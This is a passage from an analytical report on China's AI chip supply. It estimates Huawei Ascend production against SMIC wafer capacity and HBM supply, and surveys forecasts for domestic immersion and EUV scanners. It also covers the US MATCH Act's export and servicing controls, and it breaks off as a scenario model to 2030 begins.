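The forecast was much better on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to supply enough for 240,000 chips, close to the 250,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted. The agreement is partly luck, because the figures are for different chips. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT has four stacks of 24 gigabytes, half as many stacks as the 910C. Epoch AI also uses later estimates from the same research firm for CXMT's HBM capacity, so the two forecasts are not independent.

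Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling. Under that assumption, they were right that Huawei could not build many HBM-equipped chips from Chinese parts alone, but they wrongly treated this as a limit on all Ascend production.

### How many wafers the accelerators need

The production estimate can be checked against SMIC's capacity by converting chips to wafers. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s implies 2.14 million logic dies. A wafer fits about 140 dies, of which 35 to 57 per cent would work at the defect densities used earlier. SMIC would need to process only 2,200 to 3,600 wafers a month to make these dies, or 2,800 to 4,500 if packaging ruins a fifth of them.

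Huawei's 430,000 910Cs are far fewer, but they need at least as many wafers because their dies are larger. Assuming the same packaging losses, they would take 2,800 to 6,300 wafers a month if SMIC made every die. All of Huawei's accelerators for 2026 would then require 5,600 to 10,800. Estimates of China's advanced capacity at the start of the year ranged from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month, with 60,000 forecast for later in 2026.

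Patel and colleagues similarly wrote that SMIC would need only a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity to make more than a million dies. At 45,000 wafers a month, a million 910C dies a year would take 6 per cent of capacity at the lower defect density and 13 per cent at the higher one. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month. They must have meant per year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size before any losses.

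Phone processors probably take the largest share of the remaining wafers. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and every 10 million Kirin processors made a year, at about 137 square millimetres each, need 2,200 to 2,600 wafers a month. The table uses 40 million processors a year, only as an illustration.

Cambricon is the largest known rival for the remaining wafers. It aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by adjusting its commitments to other important customers, such as Huawei. In the table, each Cambricon chip is assumed to use as much silicon as a 910C.

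| Product | Units a year | Wafers per month at 0.14 defects per cm² | Wafers per month at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 2,800 | 4,500 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 2,800 | 6,300 |
| Kirin phone processors | 40 million (assumed) | 8,800 | 10,400 |
| Cambricon accelerators | 500,000 (target) | 3,300 | 7,300 |
| Total | | 17,700 | 28,500 |

These products alone would fill a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, but would leave about a third to three-fifths of a 45,000-wafer capacity unused. SMIC also has other customers. Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers competing for its 7nm capacity in July 2026, and Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) reports that one designer, MetaX, began mass production of its C600 in May using only domestic manufacturing. But smaller firms are unlikely to have used the remaining 15,000 or more wafers a month. According to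 a Wall Street Journal report cited by TrendForce, they had trouble getting wafers in late 2025, and some, including MetaX, turned to older processes and linked several smaller chips together.

Lower yields could account for more of the difference. For the Ascends alone to use 20,000 wafers a month, the defect density would have to be about 0.37 per square centimetre. About 23 per cent of the 950's dies would then work, but only 9 per cent of the 910C's. Goldman Sachs also assumes a yield of about 23 per cent for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. Yields that low are possible on N+3, which is new, but less likely on the older process used for the 910C.

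SMIC may also have made dies that nobody has packaged. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough logic dies for 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 but enough HBM for only 805,000. If the missing 370,000 were 910Cs, about 740,000 dies were left over, almost as many as are needed for the 910Cs made in 2026. Huawei would then need few new wafers for that chip, which widens the gap between wafers used and capacity, unless SMIC is still making surplus dies.

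The simplest explanation is that SMIC was processing fewer advanced wafers than its installed capacity allowed. Output of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month would be enough for all the products in the table. It would also fall between the "fewer than 20,000" that Nikkei's sources gave in February 2026, according to TrendForce, and the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated for installed capacity.

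### Whether memory or wafers limit production

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both think HBM limits Huawei's production. As evidence, Patel and colleagues cite their estimate of unused logic and the fact that, in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. Patel and colleagues also calculated that, with unlimited HBM, China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would take 33,000 to 73,000 wafers a month, so it is realistic only if SMIC has the lower defect density and gives Huawei most of its advanced capacity.

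Liang and Li's view that SMIC's 7nm capacity is the immediate constraint conflicts less with this than it seems, because they compared that capacity with Chinese companies' ability to design chips, not with the supply of memory.

Both sides can be right because the chips need different memory. The 950PR does not use HBM, so an HBM shortage does not directly limit how many Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware expected the 750,000 planned for 2026 to fall short of demand. Another 10,000 wafers a month for a year would yield enough dies for 2.4 to 3.8 million more 950PRs. If the 950PR's memory takes no more wafers than ordinary DRAM, that many chips would need 5 to 8 per cent of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei has not added this production, which suggests that SMIC does not have 10,000 wafers a month to spare or that something else, such as packaging, is limiting 950PR output.

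HBM probably limits production of the 950DT. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the chip's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply. The 950PR's price had risen by about 20 per cent some months earlier. Both versions use the same compute die, so a wafer shortage would affect both, and the larger increase for the 950DT suggests a memory shortage. The evidence is weaker because the two price rises came months apart. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

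Packaging has also caused shortages. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei could not meet demand partly because it is difficult to put two dies into one package, and that this had helped Cambricon win customers. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon has no easy way around the memory shortage either, because its accelerators need HBM.

A second foundry, Hua Hong, plans to make several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise. At SMIC's yields, that would be about enough for all of Huawei's 950s, although a new line will probably have lower yields at first.

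### Huawei's accelerated plan and the path to 2028

In September 2026, Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027 and scheduled a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Ma reports that Huawei plans to release improved chips every year until 2029.

Launching new chips faster does not necessarily increase total computing power. Huawei says each generation will have twice the computing power of the one before, but Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the improvement would have to come from putting more silicon in each package. A 960 with twice as much silicon would use twice as much wafer area, so SMIC's wafers would produce about the same total computing power as before.

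Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, also admitted that production could not meet even Chinese demand, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Peddie (2026) made the same point in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The 960's supernode will connect 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488, a cut of 74 per cent. Experts cited by SETN blamed shortages of both manufacturing capacity and HBM, but the cut could also be a design choice, since Huawei has changed the system's optical links and can join supernodes into clusters of up to 100,000 chips.

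Epoch AI models what Huawei could make through 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. The estimate excludes smuggled memory, the old stockpile and chips like the 950PR. Production would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia's would be nearly 100 million.

Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end figures and includes the five-month production lag. Together, these assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but they matter less for later years if growth slows. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more chips of their own.

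On this path, two years of growth in Chinese HBM production would do little more than replace the other memory Huawei used in 2026. Huawei's output could even fall in 2027 if its foreign stockpile ran out and it stopped making chips without HBM. A fall is less likely because the 960PR may use lower-bandwidth memory, as the 950PR does, although Huawei has released few details of how it makes its memory. Smuggling could add to Huawei's HBM supply. In a case that Epoch AI calls implausibly large, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and still produces only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

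SMIC would need few wafers to match China's HBM supply. At the 950's ratio of computing power to silicon, 1 million H100-equivalents would take 5,200 to 8,300 wafers a month, at most about a tenth of the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. Wafers would become scarce again if Huawei made many more chips with slower memory, or paired more logic with each gigabyte of HBM to make the HBM supply go further.

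## How soon Chinese-made scanners could replace imported ones

China's imported scanners need to last only until Chinese companies can build machines that do the same work. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion scanners, with about five planned for the year. A month earlier, the most detailed public forecast had predicted that the first commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7nm-class chips would arrive in 2032 at the earliest. The news does not necessarily contradict the forecast, because a scanner on trial at 28nm is still several steps short of one that a fab would use for its finest layers.

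Replacing imported scanners also depends on how many China can build each year. China received an estimated 40 to 51 immersion scanners from ASML in 2026 and has 300 to 350 in all. The Shanghai company reportedly plans to build about 20 in 2027. At that rate, it would need at least 15 years to build as many as China already has.

### From prototype to volume production

A prototype prints patterns in the toolmaker's workshop. At first delivery, a machine reaches a fab, where engineers run trial wafers on it, often for many months. According to the trade site All About Industries, besides fine enough lines, a fab needs steady throughput, few defects, accurate overlay and long periods without a breakdown.

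A scanner that passes these trials can make 28nm chips for sale. It may still be unsuitable for 7nm, where multipatterning demands much better overlay. The label "volume production" can mean either that a toolmaker builds many scanners or that a fab makes many chips with them.

ASML took 14 years to get through these stages, from its first immersion scanner in 2004 to TSMC's commercial 7nm production in 2018, according to the AI Futures Project.

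### SMEE's attempts since 2002

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was China's main hope for a domestic scanner for most of this period. In 2002, the state assigned it to build a dry scanner that uses 193nm light. That effort fell well short, and the government started another in 2008. SMEE earned about $50 million in the early 2010s from a KrF scanner, an older type that uses 248nm light, but dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011, it built a prototype of the SSA600, a 90nm-class dry scanner. The AI Futures Project found negligible sales of the SSA600, although SMEE said in May 2025 that the machine had entered mass production, according to TrendForce. SMEE's only steady sales have been of even coarser machines, mostly for packaging.

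SMEE's 28nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, has a history of doubtful announcements. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder said online that the company had made one, then promptly deleted the post. (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributes the deleted claim to state media instead.) Two years later, China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with the model number SSC800/10, which set off rumours that this was the 28nm machine. It turned out to be a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110nm and an overlay of 15nm, compared with 2.4nm or better for ASML's 1980i.

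SMEE has made bolder claims in 2026. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* reported in March that SMEE staff said the company's lithography technology was entirely in-house and in mass production. At the same trade fair, according to a Chinese online post, the company said that its 28nm immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation. In November, DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported SMEE's latest claim, that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its systems for wafer fabs are Chinese and that the equipment is moving into volume production. These systems include dry scanners, so the claim may not refer to an immersion machine. No chipmaker has publicly confirmed any of these claims.

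### The machines of 2025 and 2026

A younger company, Yuliangsheng, appears to have moved faster. It was founded around 2022 and is affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a 28nm immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, with the aim of using such machines in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009.

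On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reported that most of the parts were Chinese but some critical ones came from Japan, and that late deliveries from local suppliers had held back output.

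A day later, Potkin (2026) of Reuters, citing one unnamed person, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Potkin found firmer evidence in corporate records that the company is a serious venture. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. None of the companies involved answered questions.

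The reports of production therefore come from at most three anonymous people, and possibly only two, because Reuters' source could be one of The Information's. The evidence for a trial machine at SMIC is somewhat stronger, because the Financial Times reported it separately and has since reported on it again. Five machines hardly amount to "mass production", since they equal less than 4 per cent of the 130 or so immersion scanners that ASML ships in a year.

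Later reports give different numbers. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five scanners, which would have completed the year's plan by summer. In September, sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the reports attribute the work to different companies. The 12 may include Aishengna's five, or the total may be 17.

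According to the September report, SMIC and other foundries have bought Yuliangsheng's scanners and are testing them, and Huawei is testing them on its own lines. These tests use simpler chips than the AI processors the scanners are meant for. SMIC still relies on ASML for production. Tom's Hardware reported that no throughput or overlay figures for the new machines were public as of August. There is no public evidence yet that they can make 28nm chips in quantity.

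### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast, written with The Substrate, estimates when China will get domestic immersion scanners capable of 7nm production into large-scale commercial use. It starts with a base rate, an estimate drawn from how long the same task took in the past. The base rate comes almost entirely from ASML's history, because ASML has 98.7 per cent of the immersion market.

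One method measures how long the world's chip industry took to get from its first DUV tools to 7nm production, then adds that time to the date China started. The other starts from the ASML machine most similar to China's best one and adds the years ASML needed from there. Each method has an early and a late version.

| Method | Interval in ASML's or the industry's history | Years | Starting point in China | Result |
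|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, early | Nikon's first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Industry, late | ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| Product, early | ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Product, late | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

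The median of 2035 comes from the midpoints of the two methods, which are 2035 and 2034.5. The range of 2032 to 2038 shows how the estimate varies with plausible choices of start and end date. It is not a confidence interval and does not give the probability that China will succeed earlier or later.

The AI Futures Project uses these dates as a starting point and lists reasons to adjust them, but doesn't estimate how many years each adjustment would be. Several of the reasons favor earlier dates. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, and they can take apart the ASML machines they already have. Chinese companies have hired former ASML staff, and hackers have broken into ASML's systems several times. The third phase of the state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. AI could speed up the software and simulation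 work, though engineers would still have to run physical experiments.

Other factors would delay the switch to Chinese-made scanners. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners whenever they could buy from ASML, which has limited what Chinese toolmakers could learn, since toolmakers learn most from machines that run real wafers. Engineers at SMIC and CXMT also have less experience than those at TSMC, Intel and Samsung who helped ASML find faults. A low-yield process also makes it harder to tell whether the scanner or some other step spoiled a wafer. Chinese component suppliers are mostly young firms that grew out of universities and state laboratories.

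The method has two weaknesses. ASML had little reason to build a 7nm-class scanner in 2010, because no chipmaker was ready to make 7nm chips. The 11 years from 2007 to 2018 therefore reflect the pace of the whole industry as well as the difficulty of building the scanner. SMIC already has a 7nm-class process and needs only another machine to run it on, which suggests an earlier date. SMEE is also a poor stand-in for the companies now leading. Yuliangsheng had a machine on trial about three years after its founding, while SMEE had no immersion scanner in commercial use after more than 20 years.

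On the other hand, matching the Yuliangsheng prototype to ASML's 2007 machines may overstate how advanced it is. If the prototype has imported lenses, as later reports suggest, a fully Chinese version would be further behind. Each year of error in the match shifts the result by a year.

The July news changes the forecast little. The AI Futures Project had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan to start mass production in 2027, and a few trial machines a year sooner would make the product-level dates perhaps a year earlier.

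### Why UBS's date is earlier

In September 2026, UBS analysts gave a much shorter estimate. They expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They also think Chinese lithography is now about where ASML was in 2004.

UBS probably has a less capable machine in mind. None of the published accounts of its forecast mentions 7nm. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* describes the milestone as making immersion scanners in large numbers and starting to use them for actual chips, which a 28nm scanner could satisfy. ASML's history fits that reading. It shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the 1950i five years later, so China would reach roughly the 1950i stage two to five years from now.

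ASML then needed six more years to ship the 1980Di, and TSMC began 7nm production three years after that. On this reading, adding six to nine years to UBS's dates gives 2034 to 2040, which overlaps with most of the AI Futures Project's range. If UBS instead meant scanners good enough for 7nm-class layers, the two forecasts are one to ten years apart.

The evidence behind the UBS forecast is narrower than its conclusion. The analysts, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, studied patents for light sources and lasers, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. A surge in patents shows that engineers are working on a problem, but it is little evidence that their lasers run reliably for months, and no evidence about the lens or the wafer stage. The forecast has the advantage of using what Chinese companies are doing now, whereas the base rates assume that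 they will repeat ASML's pace.

Other opinions vary on the timing. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. A group of Chinese chip executives and academics has proposed that China aim for stable production on a domestic 14nm line and trial operation of a fully domestic 7nm line during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. If a trial line were running in 2030, large-scale use could follow a few years later.

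Chinese scanners may also be useful before they are "commercially viable". They have to compete with ASML's only while fabs can buy from ASML, so if imports stopped, fabs would have reason to use even inferior ones. At half the ideal rate for an ASML 1980i, 25 Chinese scanners (the reported plans for 2026 and 2027 together) could print about 46,000 7nm-class wafers a month, close to the highest estimate of China's capacity in early 2026. They would need good enough overlay, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Even scanners that never get beyond 28nm would help, because fabs could use them for older chips and free the imported scanners for advanced ones.

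Government policy makes fabs more likely to accept Chinese-made scanners. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, expects the domestic scanners to take several years to approach the productivity of ASML's, but thinks tighter American restrictions could shorten that time by pushing fabs to work with local toolmakers.

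### The parts that could cause delay

Lin describes Huawei as the effort's project manager, investing in suppliers and persuading fabs to try their machines. A DUV scanner has about a dozen major component groups. China trails furthest in the lens and the light source, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

The German company Zeiss has supplied all of ASML's projection lenses since 1983. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machine also uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders thought the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If they came from old scanners, the supply of used lenses limits how many machines Yuliangsheng can build. Huawei's venture arm and a Huawei-backed fund have invested in a possible replacement supplier, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics.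 The fund paid about $15 million for a 37 per cent stake in 2023, valuing the company at around $40 million. By comparison, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes ASML's optics had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024.

Immersion scanners get their light from an excimer laser, which fires thousands of pulses a second. A weak laser slows the scanner, and an unsteady one exposes the wafer unevenly. Lin says building such a laser is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult. Cymer (an ASML subsidiary), Gigaphoton of Japan and Coherent have more than 80 per cent of the market. The Chinese contender is Beijing RSLaser. Tom's Hardware describes its 193nm prototype as suited to 90nm- and 65nm-class scanners, generations behind what a 28nm immersion machine needs. But according to Chinese reports, SMEE's 28nm scanner uses an RSLaser source, so the company may have a better laser than the known prototype.

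At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner has 13 seconds to expose more than 80 fields on each wafer, and the wafer stage must position each field to within a few nanometres. According to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026), the Chinese chip executives claimed breakthroughs in dual-stage platforms, optics and lasers in early 2026, but considered combining these parts into one machine the harder problem. An overlay figure for the new scanners would be the best test of both the stage and the integration.

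Each new scanner also needs its own coating track. If Japan stopped Tokyo Electron from selling tracks to China, a finished Chinese scanner could lack one suitable for 7nm-class work.

Fabs also need a continual supply of photoresist, and a shortage would stop imported scanners as well as Chinese ones. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5 per cent of the resist for 193nm light, and Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for 193nm immersion resist. One of them, Nata Opto-electronic, passed a customer's tests in December 2020 but has sold little since. The chairman of another, Xuzhou B&C, has said that mass production of China's most important advanced resists is five years away.

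### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-run project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei, had completed it early that year using parts from older ASML machines. It generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

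Either date would be for a first working chip, which comes long before commercial production. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, but chipmakers did not use its EUV tools commercially until 2019. The AI Futures Project, using the same methods as for immersion scanners, estimates dates between 2037 and 2044 for large-scale 5nm production with Chinese EUV machines. UBS does not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade.

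The light source is still well short of production standard. A team under Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5 per cent needed for commercial use. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different design, while ASML's production light sources deliver about 600 watts. Reuters' sources said the precision optics were also a major difficulty, as they are for the immersion scanners.

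## How long the existing tools could support growth under tighter controls

China may have to rely on imported scanners for its advanced chips into the 2030s, since the most detailed forecast has domestic replacements arriving between 2032 and 2038. Foreign governments could ban sales of new scanners, or also cut off the spare parts and engineers that keep the existing ones running. In the rough model below, China could still nearly triple its 7nm-class capacity by 2030 under a sales ban alone. If servicing ended too, capacity could grow more slowly or collapse, depending on how quickly the scanners deteriorated.

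### Three kinds of runway

Runway means how long China could keep up or increase its output of advanced chips once new foreign supply stops. It depends on:

- how long tools in storage allow new production lines to open;
- how many scanners can move from older chips to advanced ones;
- how fast working tools decline without foreign parts and engineers.

SMIC and CXMT have both bought equipment ahead of need, but the number of immersion scanners in storage is not public. If Chinese fabs had 20 in storage, running at half the ideal rate, they could print about 37,000 7nm-class wafers a month. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity a year, so 20 scanners would support about one year of that growth.

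Far more capacity could come from scanners that now make older chips. China has 300 to 350 immersion scanners, and producing 60,000 7nm-class wafers a month would take only about 32 of them running at half the ideal rate. Hua Hong's 7nm project will show whether a company other than SMIC can convert a mature production line.

Using the existing tools to make more 7nm-class wafers would reduce the supply of mature chips. A 7nm-class wafer takes about 40 immersion exposures. If a 28nm wafer takes ten, which is only an assumption, a fab gives up four 28nm wafers for every 7nm wafer it gains. Chinese officials would have to decide how many chips for cars and appliances to give up to make more AI processors.

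Foreign governments have little control over whether a fab changes its products, because it can do so without importing a scanner. The American Enterprise Institute recommends restricting tools based on what they can make, not what the buyer declares, and applying the same test to servicing. Under that rule, a fab could not get a scanner capable of 7nm work serviced, even if the fab was making older chips and was not on a restricted list.

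### The MATCH Act

The main proposal for tighter controls is the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would bring Dutch and Japanese controls up to American standards. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as H.R. 8170 on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as S. 4281 on 13 April.

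The largest gap between the three countries' rules is in servicing. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, as the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The original bills would close the gap in three steps:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies would list the tools and fabs that the controls cover.
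2. American diplomats would press the Netherlands, Japan and any other supplier country to adopt matching controls within 150 days of the law's enactment.
3. If a country did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over its toolmakers' exports and impose the controls itself. Any American content above zero would be enough to justify this.

Both bills covered all immersion scanners. The House version specified that this applied regardless of overlay, which would cover the NXT:1965i, the older model that current limits appear not to cover. The bills also covered cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools, and the etch and deposition tools that make the vertical connections in HBM.

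Selling or servicing these tools anywhere in China would require a licence, and the government's policy would be to refuse it. So ASML could no longer service an immersion scanner even in a fab that made only 28nm chips, unless the fab was foreign-owned and already running. A broader ban, covering anything the United States could bring under its export rules, would apply to Chinese toolmakers, fabs making advanced chips, and all the fabs of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong.

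Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected. Baumgartner then offered a narrower text, Freifeld of Reuters reported in April 2026. The table compares the original bills with that replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | Original House and Senate bills | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
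| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Immersion scanners | Countrywide controls | Countrywide controls |
| Cryogenic etch and cobalt deposition tools | Countrywide controls | No longer listed by name |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with no policy of refusal |
| Companies covered by name or by reference to an earlier law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at fabs already under US restrictions |
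| Expiry | Five years (House); none (Senate) | Five years |

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* counts the ban on DUV lithography as the only countrywide tool ban left after the changes, although the substitute also preserves existing U.S. restrictions. The substitute does not name Huawei or Hua Hong, but it still covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, so it would apply to Hua Hong's 7nm line.

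The change to servicing matters more. Officials could refuse licences for advanced fabs and grant them for mature ones, or they could approve nearly every application. The text is not entirely clear on this point. One clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", and the clause before it sets a presumption of denial for exports. Another provision states that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the step in which the United States acts alone.

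A longer deadline also gives Chinese fabs more time to buy tools. At the estimated 2026 rate of about 45 immersion scanners a year, China would receive 30 more in 240 days, or 37 if the U.S. government used the extension. At the 2024 rate of about 90 a year, the totals would be 59 and 74. To get the extension, officials would have to report to Congress on what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

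### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50's *HR8170* (2026). The record marks the bill as amended, so the committee's final text may differ in places from the substitute. In the Senate, S. 4281 went to the banking committee.

Supporters have since tried to attach the controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost without fail. The House approved its version in July, as House Republicans (2026) announced. In mid-November, Republicans were still seeking to add chip restrictions to the bill, and the MATCH Act was one of at least four bills lawmakers were pressing for, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill on 3 December, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers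 Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The MATCH Act was therefore a candidate for inclusion in early December and had not become law.

News reports also differ on what the act would do. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still said allies would have 150 days to comply, which matches the Senate bill but not the House substitute. Other reports describe a complete ban on servicing, which only the original bills clearly contained. Negotiators could still choose either chamber's wording.

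### What servicing a scanner involves

Every version of the bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training and technical advice, whether in person or remote. Because this covers installation, a strict ban would also affect scanners in storage, which Chinese fabs would have to set up without ASML's help.

A scanner that runs day and night needs constant attention. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, recalibrate tools and replace parts. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site.

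Chinese staff already do much of the work. ChinaTalk found that the two companies hire their field engineers locally, and the industry often uses subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the foreign firms left, fabs could hire the same engineers, probably at higher pay. Some specialised jobs would be harder because ASML may send people from the Netherlands or elsewhere to do them. Fabs would also lose the manufacturer's remote support and software updates.

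Spare parts are a more serious problem. A scanner's laser eventually wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer or Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether these companies could still supply a laser for a scanner that ASML was no longer allowed to service. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute. Unauthorised suppliers also sell many kinds of chip-tool parts, some made from leaked designs. Zeiss's lenses would be especially hard to replace. Fabs could strip some scanners to repair others, but this would shrink the fleet.

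Opinions vary widely on how fast the scanners would decline. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the tools would be inoperable within a year, but it does not expect Chinese fabs to stop suddenly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. These estimates are little more than informed guesses, because neither failure rates nor the size of China's spare-parts stocks appears to be public.

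Scanners would probably become less accurate and spend more time out of service before they stopped working. A scanner whose overlay had worsened could still print 28nm chips after it became too inaccurate for the finest layers of a 7nm-class process. Advanced capacity could therefore fall faster than the number of working scanners, unless fabs saved their best machines and parts for advanced chips.

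### What happened after American engineers left

The American rules of October 2022 ended official servicing of the American etch, deposition and measurement tools on SMIC's 7nm lines, which makes them a partial test of tighter controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity kept growing anyway, and a chip made with its finer N+3 process appeared in a phone in 2025.

This does not show that SMIC could manage without ASML. ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service their own machines, and Chinese substitutes for etch and deposition tools are much better than those for scanners. American spare parts could still legally reach the older fab at the other end of SMIC's wafer bridge. The loss of servicing may also have caused problems that capacity figures do not reflect. SemiAnalysis, for example, partly blamed export controls for SMIC's poor yields. Records of how often the American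 tools broke down would be much better evidence, but none appear to be public.

### Three cases to 2030

A simple model can show how sales, conversion and servicing interact. It is an illustration and not a forecast, because several of its inputs are guesses. It counts only immersion scanners and assumes that fabs can get enough of every other tool. The assumptions are:

- **Start.** At the end of 2026, 32 scanners make advanced logic. Each prints 1,850 7nm-class wafers a month, half the ideal rate, for a total of 59,000. This is close to the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC.
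- **Storage.** Fabs have 20 scanners in storage and install five of them a year on advanced lines.
- **Conversion.** Ten scanners a year move from mature to advanced chips, about 3 per cent of China's stock.
- **Imports.** Under present rules China receives 45 immersion scanners a year, and nine of them go to advanced logic.
- **Decline.** Without foreign servicing, every scanner loses 10 per cent of its remaining output each year.

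Capacity after a given number of years is then

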